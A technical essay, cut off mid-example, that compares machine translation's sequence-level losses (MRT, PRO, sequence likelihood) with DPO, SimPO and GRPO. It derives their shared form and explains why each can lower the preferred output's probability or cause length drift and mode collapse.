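# What machine translation's history of sequence-level training predicts about the failures of preference optimization

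## How translation systems and language models are trained on whole outputs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. It appeared in 2023 and soon became a common step in turning a model that only continues text into one that gives useful answers. But models trained with DPO or closely related methods can become wordy, repeat themselves, and assign less probability to the preferred responses than they did before training.

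From 2003 on, machine translation researchers trained their systems using scores for whole translations instead of single words. They ran into failures that look much like those of preference optimization, and they tried several remedies. Whether their experience is a useful guide to preference optimization depends on how much the two kinds of training have in common.

### The probability of a text

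A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A neural translation system does the same, with the source sentence as an extra input. The probability of a whole output is then a product, as Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, sets out for all such systems. For an input x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

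p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The last token is a special end marker, and generation stops when the model produces it. So the model has no separate setting for length. An output is short if the end marker was likely early on.

Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities is awkward, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. No term in the sum can be positive, so an extra token can never raise the total, and this causes many of the problems with length. If every token has probability 0.5, a 20-token text has a log-probability of −13.9 and a 40-token text has one of −27.7, although the tokens in both are equally predictable.

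The basic way to train such a model is token-level likelihood training. It takes a correct text, such as a human translation, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each token given the correct tokens before it. The loss, the number that training reduces, is minus the sum above. When the model has already been pretrained on a large body of general text, this procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

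### Why train on whole outputs

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed to two weaknesses of token-level training. One, which they called exposure bias, is that the model always continues a correct text during training but has to continue its own output at test time. An early wrong word puts the model in a position unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next word more likely to be wrong too, so errors accumulate.

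An earlier remedy was to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the correct text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose the correct text is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The next target is still the fifth word of the correct text, so training pushes the model to write "walk" again. Doing better requires some way to judge the output the model actually produced.

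The other weakness is that systems are trained to predict the next word, but translation researchers compare them by scoring their finished translations. For most of this period, the usual score was BLEU.

BLEU measures what fraction of the word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation. It computes this fraction separately for single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four, and takes the geometric mean of the four results. These fractions are precisions, so they measure how much of the output matches the reference and ignore what the output leaves out. To stop very short outputs from scoring well, BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the output's.

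Suppose the eight-word reference is "the committee will publish its report on Monday". Output A is "the committee will publish its report". Every word and sequence in it matches the reference, so all four precisions are 1, and so is their mean. The brevity penalty of exp(1 − 8/6) reduces the score to 0.72. Output B is "the committee will release its report on Monday". Its precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, with a geometric mean of exactly 0.5, and it has no brevity penalty. Output B is a good translation that uses a synonym, yet it scores well below output A, which omits the date. Without the brevity penalty, output A would score 1 and the gap would be wider. There is no matching penalty for outputs that are too long, though extra words lower the precisions.

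Two features of BLEU make it hard to train on. If an output shares no sequence of four words with the reference, its four-word precision is zero, which makes the whole score zero. This hardly matters when BLEU is computed over a test set of thousands of sentences, but it matters a lot for a single sentence, so methods that score one sentence at a time use a smoothed version. Worse, BLEU is not differentiable. A small change in the parameters usually leaves the output words, and therefore the score, unchanged, which gives ordinary gradient methods no direction in which to adjust the parameters.

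### Candidate sets, and four ways to use them

Sequence-level training is any training on a score or comparison of whole outputs. In principle, it could use the average score of everything a system might output, but there are too many possible outputs to score. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible outputs of just ten words. The loss instead compares a small number of outputs per input, called the candidate set, which the model itself usually generates.

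Candidates can come from random sampling, token by token, or from the search that systems already run when they translate. The simplest method, greedy search, takes the most probable token at each step. It can miss the most probable output overall, because that output may begin with a less probable token. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping only the k best partial outputs at each step, where k is the beam size. The computation grows in proportion to k. Ranzato and colleagues put the usual gain at one or two BLEU points (on the customary scale from 0 to 100). The outputs in the final beam can then be used as the candidate set.

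The oldest of the four main methods is minimum error rate training, which Franz Och introduced in 2003. Translation systems were then statistical rather than neural, and they scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features, such as a measure of fluency or the word count. Only the weights remained to be tuned. Och's method alternated between translating a small set of sentences to collect candidates and searching for weights under which the top-ranked candidates got the best evaluation score.

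Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning As Ranking*, objected that this method looks only at the top candidate. Two sets of weights can pick the same winner but order the other candidates quite differently, and the method treats them as equal. It also worked poorly with more than a few features. Their alternative, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), trains the system to predict which of two candidate translations of a sentence, a or b, has the higher BLEU score. If f(a) and f(b) are the lists of feature values and w the weights, the system ranks a above b exactly when w · (f(a) − f(b)) is positive. This makes tuning a binary classification problem, which standard software can solve. To keep the number of pairs manageable, PRO samples them, favoring pairs with a large difference in BLEU.

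In outline, PRO already learns from a better and a worse output for the same input. Hopkins and May tested it on translation from Urdu, Arabic and Chinese into English, with 15 to 6,333 features. It did about as well as the leading methods and ran fast, and its results varied less than those of minimum error rate training over five identical runs. It later proved to have trouble with output length.

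Neural systems, which largely displaced statistical ones in the following years, have millions of parameters to train, whereas the older tuning methods adjusted only a handful of weights. Ranzato and colleagues proposed training neural systems with MIXER, which borrows from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it tries. The model generates a translation, BLEU supplies the reward, and the update makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. BLEU doesn't have to be differentiable, because the gradient runs only through the model's probabilities. A model with random parameters would almost never produce anything worth rewarding, so MIXER starts with a model trained at the token level and gradually shifts to training on the reward. With greedy search, MIXER beat the token-level baseline on translation, summarization and image captioning, even when the baseline used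 a beam of ten.

In the same year, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) brought minimum risk training (MRT) to neural systems in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. For each source sentence, they sampled up to 100 candidates from the model and added the reference translation. MRT raises the average score of this set, weighting each candidate by its probability relative to the others. An exponent on the probabilities, α, controls how sharply the weights favor the likelier candidates. In one of their examples, three candidates have scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an average score of 0.50. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 put the candidates in the right order and raise the average to 0.71. Weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 keep that order but raise the average to 0.83, so MRT can keep improving the average after the order is right by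 moving more probability to the top candidate.

### From preference pairs to DPO

A chatbot's answer has no reference translation to match, and nobody has a formula for its quality. What people can do fairly reliably is compare. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. To turn such labels into something numerical, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ is

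σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probability is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.73 when they differ by 1, and 0.88 when they differ by 2. It depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

Before DPO, the standard use of such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback. It begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers then train a separate reward model, which learns to predict the labels under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Finally the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score minus a penalty:

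maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here E means the average over prompts and over responses from p, the model being trained. The reference model, p_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p_ref, and β sets how large the penalty is for moving. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and keeps the responses from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. The procedure works, but it requires holding several models in memory and generating many responses.

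Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the penalized objective has a known exact solution:

p_opt(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each of them up or down according to the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, as it is a sum over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

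r(x, y) = β · log(p_opt(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt only, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains are probabilities that the two language models can supply directly. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the dispreferred one, the DPO loss for a pair is

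L = −log σ( β · (log p(y⁺ | x) − log p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β · (log p(y⁻ | x) − log p_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The expression inside σ is the margin: how much the model's log-probability has gone up for the preferred response since the start, less the same change for the dispreferred one, times β.

At the start of training, p and p_ref are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of y⁺ from −40 to −36 and lowers that of y⁻ from −38 to −43, the margin becomes 0.1 × (4 + 5) = 0.9 and the loss drops to 0.34.

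Each DPO update pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down. The update is weighted, and the weight is large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the weight can make the model degenerate. With the weight, DPO matched or beat the older procedure on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, in experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

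### SimPO and length normalization

The log-probabilities in the DPO loss are sums over tokens, with the dependence on length that sums bring. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced them with averages and dropped the reference model. If |y| is the number of tokens in y, their loss is

L = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log p(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) · log p(y⁻ | x) − γ )

The new symbol γ in the loss sets a target for the preferred response's minimum lead. Meng and colleagues mostly used a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

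They argued for the change on the grounds that the average log-probability is close to the quantity that guides generation, which uses no reference model. DPO can satisfy its own loss without giving the preferred response the higher average log-probability. After DPO training, they found, the preferred response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. They also argued that with summed log-probabilities and no reference model, a preferred response that is longer starts at a disadvantage, and the model has to inflate the probability of long texts to compensate.

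An intermediate version keeps the reference model but divides each response's log-ratio by its length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes experiments with both the summed loss and this one, which it takes from the OLMo family of open models. The β values of different versions are not comparable, because averages are much smaller than sums. The length-normalized run on OLMo used a β of 5, fifty times the 0.1 common for ordinary DPO.

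### Where DPO stands in 2026

DPO took a few months to catch on. According to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, people first had to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β showed in October 2023 that DPO could work, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B later used it. By late 2024 the usual open training recipe was supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as running the code or comparing the answer with a known one.

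The leading open-weight models have since moved away from DPO. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, identify the turning point as DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the center of the recipe. In their summaries, which run to June 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 go straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek V4 trains more than ten specialist models and merges them by distillation. A single general model generates its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the specialist for each response's domain. None of the three has a DPO stage in these summaries. Developers of such models who still use preferences tend to include them as part of the reward.

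Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, suspects that this is partly fashion and that few labs have run the comparisons that would settle it. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert offers another explanation. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on the outputs of other, stronger models, which leaves small flaws that DPO is good at fixing, and a cleaner recipe leaves fewer of them. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes DPO as a path to a solid model but not to the best one.

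DPO is still common among fully open and smaller models. Lambert's lecture lists SmolLM 3, Olmo 3, Liquid AI's LFM2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025. Olmo 3's DPO training used about 260,000 preference pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In 125,000 of those pairs, the preferred response simply came from a large model and the dispreferred one from a small model of the same family.

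Newer releases continue the practice. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes two Swiss models, released in October 2026, that go through DPO after reinforcement learning rather than before it. The 8-billion-parameter model uses online DPO, in which the current model generates new responses for every batch and a judge model picks the best and the worst. Online DPO alone led to short and brittle responses from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the team first gave it a round of length-normalized DPO on a fixed dataset. The preference stage raised the average over the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a small model that gets one pass of length-normalized DPO between distillation and reinforcement learning.

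### The failures in question

Three failures appear in research on both machine translation and preference optimization. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, lists them as likelihood displacement, mode collapse and length hacking.

One failure is likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the preferred output falls during training even though the loss improves. In a second, probability concentrates on the few outputs or tokens that were already the most likely. In extreme cases, the model repeats itself or gives nearly the same answer every time. A third is length drift, in which outputs become systematically shorter or longer than they should be.

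## Why translation losses and preference losses share a blind spot

Minimum risk training (MRT) averages the BLEU scores of a candidate set, while DPO starts from a statistical model of human choices. But when MRT has only two candidates, the two methods move a model's parameters in the same direction. Both losses can also fall even as the better output becomes less probable.

### MRT with two candidates

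Take one input and two outputs, y₁ and y₂, with rewards r₁ and r₂, where r₁ is the larger. Write p₁ and p₂ for their probabilities under the model. MRT gives y₁ the weight

q = p₁^α / (p₁^α + p₂^α)

and gives y₂ the rest, 1 − q. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p₁^α turns it into 1 / (1 + (p₂/p₁)^α), which is the same sigmoid function σ that appears in the Bradley-Terry model:

q = σ(α · d), where d = log p₁ − log p₂

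The average reward that MRT tries to raise is then

r₁ · q + r₂ · (1 − q) = r₂ + (r₁ − r₂) · σ(α · d)

The rewards are fixed numbers, so d is the only quantity here that training can change. The same is true of DPO. Its margin is m = β · (d − d_ref), where d_ref is the same log-probability difference under the frozen reference model. The updates that the two methods make to the parameters are proportional to

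MRT: α · (r₁ − r₂) · σ(αd) · (1 − σ(αd)) · ∇d

DPO: β · (1 − σ(m)) · ∇d

Here ∇d is the direction in parameter space that increases d fastest, and its coefficient is always positive. So on a single pair, MRT and DPO move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in how strongly.

The weights differ most for pairs that the model ranks badly. The table is for the case where α, β and the reward difference are all 1 and the reference model assigns the two outputs equal probability.

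| d | Weight in MRT | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With these settings, MRT's weight is DPO's weight times q, the share of the pair's probability that the better output already has. When q is tiny, MRT hardly changes the model, while DPO's weight is nearly at its maximum. Over a whole dataset, MRT's update therefore comes mostly from pairs on which the model is undecided, while DPO's comes mostly from pairs the model gets wrong.

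Common settings reduce this contrast. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox et al., 2019) describes an α of 0.005 as usual. At that value, MRT's weight is still 42% of its maximum when the better output's log-probability is 400 below the worse output's. DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of β/2, however badly the model ranks it.

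Recent work on reinforcement learning contains a similar derivation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group average. For responses that are simply right or wrong, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO as a contrast between every right response and every wrong one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, ignoring GRPO's limits on update size, a version of GRPO differs from DPO only by positive weights. With m right and n wrong responses, the weight is √(mn)/(m + n). It is 0.5 when half the group is right and, like MRT's weight, falls to 0 as the group becomes all right or all wrong.

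### SimPO and PRO

SimPO has an even closer relative in translation. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, took several losses that researchers had developed for linear models and applied them to neural translation. One was a sequence likelihood loss. The system generates a candidate set, and the candidate with the highest BLEU score, y*, becomes the target:

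L = −log s(y*) + log Σ s(y), where s(y) = exp( (1/|y|) · log p(y | x) )

The sum runs over the candidate set. Edunov and colleagues divided by the length |y| to avoid a bias toward short outputs. If the set contains only a better output y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss becomes

L = −log( s(y⁺) / (s(y⁺) + s(y⁻)) ) = −log σ( (1/|y⁺|) · log p(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) · log p(y⁻ | x) )

This is SimPO's loss with a scale β of 1 and a target lead γ of 0, seven years before SimPO.

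SimPO usually has different settings, with a β of at least 2 and a positive γ. Meng and colleagues tested how much γ matters on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Setting γ to 0 cut the length-corrected win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral model they had fine-tuned themselves, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. With γ at 0, SimPO has no target lead and is closer to the translation loss, but it still did better than DPO, which reached 15.1% and 26.8% on the same two models.

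In translation, the choice of sequence-level loss made little difference. Edunov and colleagues compared five of these losses on German-English, each combined with a token-level loss. The BLEU scores ranged from 32.55 to 32.84, compared with 32.23 for the best token-level training. An MRT loss scored highest, 0.16 points above the sequence likelihood loss. Two of the others were hinge losses, which stop increasing the better candidate's lead once it reaches a set margin. SLiC-HF, a preference optimization method, also uses a hinge loss.

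Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) fits the same pattern, though it tunes a linear model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Top-Rank Enhanced Listwise Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, write the probability of a translation in such a system as

p(y | x) = exp(w · f(y)) / Σ exp(w · f(y′))

where f(y) is the list of feature values, w the weights, and the sum runs over all possible translations y′. That sum is the same for any two translations of one sentence, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other, just as Z(x) cancels in the derivation of DPO. What remains is w · (f(y⁺) − f(y⁻)), the quantity that PRO classifies. Hopkins and May used a program called MegaM for the classification, which fits a logistic regression. Its loss for a pair is

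−log σ( w · (f(y⁺) − f(y⁻)) ) = −log σ( log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) )

or DPO's loss with a β of 1 and no reference model. Hopkins and May pointed out that the exact loss depends on the classifier. They got similar results from a support vector machine, which uses a hinge loss.

### What the difference leaves out

All of these losses reward a larger gap between two log-probabilities. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) write the general preference loss as a function only of log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x). The function can differ from pair to pair, which lets it include the reference model. Such a loss stays the same if both probabilities halve, and it improves if the preferred output's probability halves while the dispreferred output's falls by a larger factor. Razin and colleagues also require the function to be convex, which rules out MRT, but the point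 about falling probabilities needs only a loss that improves as the gap grows. SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token, and both averages can also fall while the gap widens.

Suppose a model has only three possible outputs. The training pair contains two of them, and the third never appears in training. The table shows the start of training and two ways it could end.

| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
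|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred output (reward 1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the dispreferred output (reward 0) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the third, unseen output | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DPO loss with β = 1 | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| MRT's average reward within the pair, with α = 1 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True expected reward if the third output is worth 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

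In both outcomes, the preferred output is four times as likely as the dispreferred one, so the DPO and MRT losses are the same for both. Yet outcome A halves the true expected reward, while outcome B raises it by almost half.

Outcome A can be an improvement. If the third output is as good as the preferred one, the expected reward rises from 0.70 to 0.95, and it still rises as long as the third output is worth more than 0.44. Razin and colleagues likewise call a fall in the preferred response's probability benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

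The outcome of training depends on how the model computes its probabilities. If each output had its own independent score, training on the pair would raise the preferred output's score, lower the rejected output's score by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. That leads to outcome B, and the preferred output's probability can only rise. But real models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so a change that raises one output's score can raise another's more.

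A small example from Hopkins and May can show this. They translate "il ne va pas" using two made-up features with weights of −2 and 1. "He does not go" has feature values of 3 and 8, for a score of 2. "He goes not" has 2 and 4, for a score of 0. Training on this pair moves the weights in the direction of the difference in feature values, (1, 4). A step of 0.2 times that difference changes the weights to −1.8 and 1.8 and the scores to 9.0 and 3.6. The logistic loss drops from 0.127 to 0.005. But the same step would raise the score of a translation outside the candidate set, with feature values of 8 and 13, from −3 to 9.0, because its second value is so large. Among these three translations, the probability of "he does not go" falls from 0.88 to 0.50, even though it was the preferred translation in the only training pair.

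### MRT does not maximize expected reward

Shen and colleagues used the candidate set as a stand-in for all possible translations, whose expected reward they wanted to maximize. Choshen and colleagues proved that rescaling the probabilities within the set makes it a different objective. Their counterexample is a model with three outputs and a single parameter θ, which lies between 0 and 0.5:

- output a has probability θ and reward 1
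- output b has probability 2θ² and reward 0
- output c has probability 1 − θ − 2θ² and reward 0.5

The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25. Raising θ makes both the best and the worst outputs more likely, and past 0.25 the harm outweighs the benefit. MRT with samples of two raises θ further. Choshen and colleagues averaged its updates over every possible sample. The average is positive up to a θ of about 0.295 and negative beyond it, so with a small enough learning rate training settles there. Maximizing the average of MRT's own objective over samples puts θ even further from 0.25, at about 0.32.

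The proof shows that an error is possible, but not that it is large. In this example, the expected reward is 0.5605 where MRT settles and 0.5625 at the true maximum, a loss of less than half a percent. The three-output table shows how much worse the error can get when the candidate set stays fixed and probability moves to outputs outside it.

REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning method on which MIXER builds, does have the guarantee. It samples outputs from the model and moves the parameters by the average of r(y) · ∇log p(y | x), which in expectation is proportional to the gradient of the true expected reward. REINFORCE never rescales probabilities within a sample, so an output that gains probability can take it from any other output. In the table, REINFORCE works on the last row, where outcome A is a step backward.

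MRT's rescaling also has an advantage. Choshen and colleagues note that when a sampled output gains probability, the unsampled ones need not lose any, which may speed up learning and also seems to limit how far the distribution narrows. A translation missing from the sample is therefore less likely to lose probability under MRT, whether it is good or bad.

In practice, MRT has done well despite the proof. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) adapted a German-English model to a new type of text using only BLEU scores as feedback. The model started at 20.4 BLEU. The best version of REINFORCE with one sample per sentence reached 24.9, and MRT with five samples reached 27.1. They accept that MRT's updates are biased but say the bias has not hurt its performance. MRT's use of several fresh samples per sentence probably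 matters more than the bias, though the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### The argument from history

Using translation's record to predict how preference optimization fails takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Translation's sequence-level losses have the same form as preference losses.
2. The failures follow from that form.
3. The conditions of training are similar enough for the failures to appear in both fields.

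If all three premises hold, preference optimization should fail in the ways translation training did, and translation's fixes are worth trying.

### How far the form is the same

The derivations above support the premise that the losses have the same form for a single pair, if "the same form" means that the loss depends only on a difference. The answer is different under a stricter standard. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents an algorithm that checks whether two preference objectives are algebraically equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same preference orderings and the same optimal decisions. Of 33 methods, nine were equivalent to DPO, and SimPO was not among them. GRPO fell outside the family that the algorithm can reduce to a standard form, because the weight of a pair depends on which other responses are in the group.

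MRT is not on Gaikwad's list, but it would probably fail the test too, because it weights each pair by the difference in reward and the algorithm rejects methods whose weights vary between pairs for the same prompt. Failing would not affect the prediction that both probabilities can fall, which requires only that the loss depend on a difference, as it does in DPO, SimPO, PRO and MRT. Predictions about which pairs dominate training, or how fast training moves, are much less secure because they require the stricter kind of equivalence.

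The reference model is the most visible difference between DPO and the translation losses, but it doesn't prevent outcome A, because it only adds a constant to each pair's difference in the loss. The DPO losses in the three-output table already include a reference model identical to the starting model, and they are still equal for outcomes A and B.

The objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO does distinguish outcome A from outcome B. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that penalty takes all three outputs into account. With β = 1 and a reward of 0 for the third output, the penalized reward is 0.40 at the start, −0.26 in outcome A and 0.50 in outcome B. DPO loses this protection because one pair gives too little information about the rewards. By the formula for the best model, outcome A is the exact solution if the third output has the highest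 reward of the three, and outcome B is the exact solution if the third output's reward lies between the other two. Both cases are consistent with a label that compares only the first two outputs. Enough comparisons involving the third output would show which case holds.

### Whether the form causes the failures

The form of the loss allows the preferred output's probability to fall but doesn't make it fall, as the case of independent scores shows. The premise that the failures follow from the form is therefore too strong as stated. For the preferred output's probability to fall, the model's shared parameters must also raise the probability of some other output, and training must fail to lower it again.

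GRPO has the same pairwise gradient as DPO up to weights, but it draws a new group of responses from the current model for each update. A bad response that gains probability soon turns up in a group, gets a low reward and loses probability again. So a loss built on differences can be fairly safe when the outputs it compares keep changing.

The weaker premise that nothing in these losses prevents the failure still holds. We should therefore expect the preferred output's probability to fall whenever the rest of the setup doesn't prevent it. This premise doesn't help much in predicting how far the probability will fall, which Razin and colleagues trace to how similarly the model represents the two responses. It helps even less in predicting length drift or the concentration of probability, which depend on further details, such as whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities and how developers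 choose the candidates.

### Differences in training conditions

During training, neural translation systems usually generate new candidates each time they return to a sentence. In outcome A, a fresh sample of two outputs would include the third output 94% of the time. BLEU would score it, and MRT would lower its probability. Ordinary DPO trains on the same pairs throughout and never generates the third output, which suggests that DPO should suffer more than translation did. The closest match in translation is a run in which Edunov and colleagues generated all candidates before training and kept them fixed. This removed about two thirds of the gain in BLEU. They suggest that the model may learn to tell the fixed candidates apart after a single update and learn little from them afterward.

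Rafailov and colleagues recommend that both responses in a pair come from the reference model. When developers use a public dataset generated by another model, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses. This makes the pairs closer to what the model would write at the start of preference training, but they stay fixed as the model changes. Online DPO, which the smaller Apertus 1.5 model uses, generates new pairs for every batch and is much closer to translation practice.

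*Two candidates and sixteen.* Edunov and colleagues generally used 16 candidates per sentence, and Shen and colleagues up to 100. A larger set doesn't change the basic problem. For any number of candidates, MRT's update is

α · Σ qᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇log pᵢ

where qᵢ is a candidate's weight and r̄ the weighted average reward. The factors qᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄) add up to zero, so multiplying the probabilities of all the candidates by the same number changes nothing in the objective. What a larger set can do is leave less outside. That helps if a few outputs hold most of the probability, as they may for a short sentence. It helps much less for a long chatbot answer. Even a 20-token text has a probability of only one in a million if each token has a probability of 0.5.

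*RLHF and IIA* (2023) extends DPO to any number of responses. Like the sequence likelihood loss, the resulting loss uses a fraction with the chosen response in the numerator and the whole set of responses in the denominator. But it measures each response by its probability relative to the reference model instead of its average probability per token. The paper warns that this version can produce "egregious behavior" when a query has more than two alternatives.

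*A few weights and billions of parameters.* Hopkins and May's smallest systems had 15 weights. For Urdu, they had 923 tuning sentences and kept up to 50 pairs per sentence in each round, or up to roughly 3,000 pairs per weight. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 reverses the ratio, with 260,000 preference pairs and about 27,000 parameters per pair. A system with 15 weights can't fit each pair separately, so it has to find a setting that works for most of them, and many of those pairs include outputs that any single pair leaves out. A large neural network can fit the same pairs in many ways, and the loss doesn't determine which one training finds. PRO's record is therefore weak evidence about probabilities in language models. MRT's record is better evidence because it comes from neural networks, although those were far smaller than current language models.

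BLEU can score any output, including new ones produced during training. A human preference label covers only two responses, and a third has no score until someone makes another comparison. BLEU also measures how much better one output is than another. MRT uses the size of that difference directly, and PRO discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.05, whereas DPO gives a narrow preference the same label as an obvious one.

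This gap has been closing, because much preference data no longer comes from people. In some experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a ranking model, and paired the best with the worst. This is close to what PRO does with BLEU, except that they did it only once, before training began. Developers could also use an automatic scorer on the responses that gain probability during training, but they would have to generate those responses first.

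## Falling probability of the preferred output

Because translation and preference losses depend only on differences between outputs' scores, they allow the better output to become less probable. Translation researchers had seen this by 2017, and many groups have since reported it in models trained with DPO.

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. The log-probability of the dispreferred responses usually falls too, and by more. Because the definition uses an average, a few large falls can outweigh many gains. If nine preferred responses each gain 5 in log-probability and a tenth loses 60, the average change is −1.5, so displacement has occurred even though most of the preferred responses became more likely. Razin and colleagues also apply the term to a single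 pair whose preferred response becomes less likely.

The harm depends on where the probability goes, which the definition doesn't specify. The displacement is benign if a model trained to prefer "No" starts to write "no" instead, but catastrophic if it starts to write "Yes".

### Adding the reference to the candidates

Shen and colleagues included the human reference in the candidate sets for MRT. Edunov and colleagues found that this could destabilize training. The model learned to assign low probabilities nearly everywhere while still scoring the reference slightly above the rest, and this ruined the candidates it generated. The same problem occurred when they used the reference as the target of the sequence likelihood loss.

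A made-up case shows why making every output less likely is an easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose the reference has an average log-probability of −2 per token, because the model would have worded it differently, and five candidates from the model have −0.5 each. With the reference as the target, the sequence likelihood loss is 3.15. Raising the reference to −0.5 reduces the loss to 1.79. Lowering the reference to −3 and the candidates to −4 reduces it further, to 1.04.

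Edunov and colleagues responded by leaving the reference out and using the model's own best-scoring candidate as the target. They describe the failure only in a sentence and a footnote, without measurements, and Shen and colleagues got good results with the reference included. The failure can therefore happen in translation, but it's unclear how often. Preference pairs can have a similar makeup when a person or a stronger model wrote the preferred response and the dispreferred one is typical of the model being trained.

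### Learning from a log of translations

Suppose a company logs the translations it shows users and the ratings users give them. To avoid showing inferior translations, it shows only the most probable one. Training a new system on such a log is called counterfactual learning. As in ordinary DPO, the ratings cover a fixed set of outputs, and any other output the new system might produce has no score.

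Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that two natural objectives for this kind of training are maximized by systems nobody would want. If r is the reward of a logged translation and p is its probability under the new system, the simple objective is the average of r · p over the log. The reweighted objective is the sum of r · p divided by the sum of p, which is a weighted average of the rewards. For example, a log might contain three sentences, with one translation each, and rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2.

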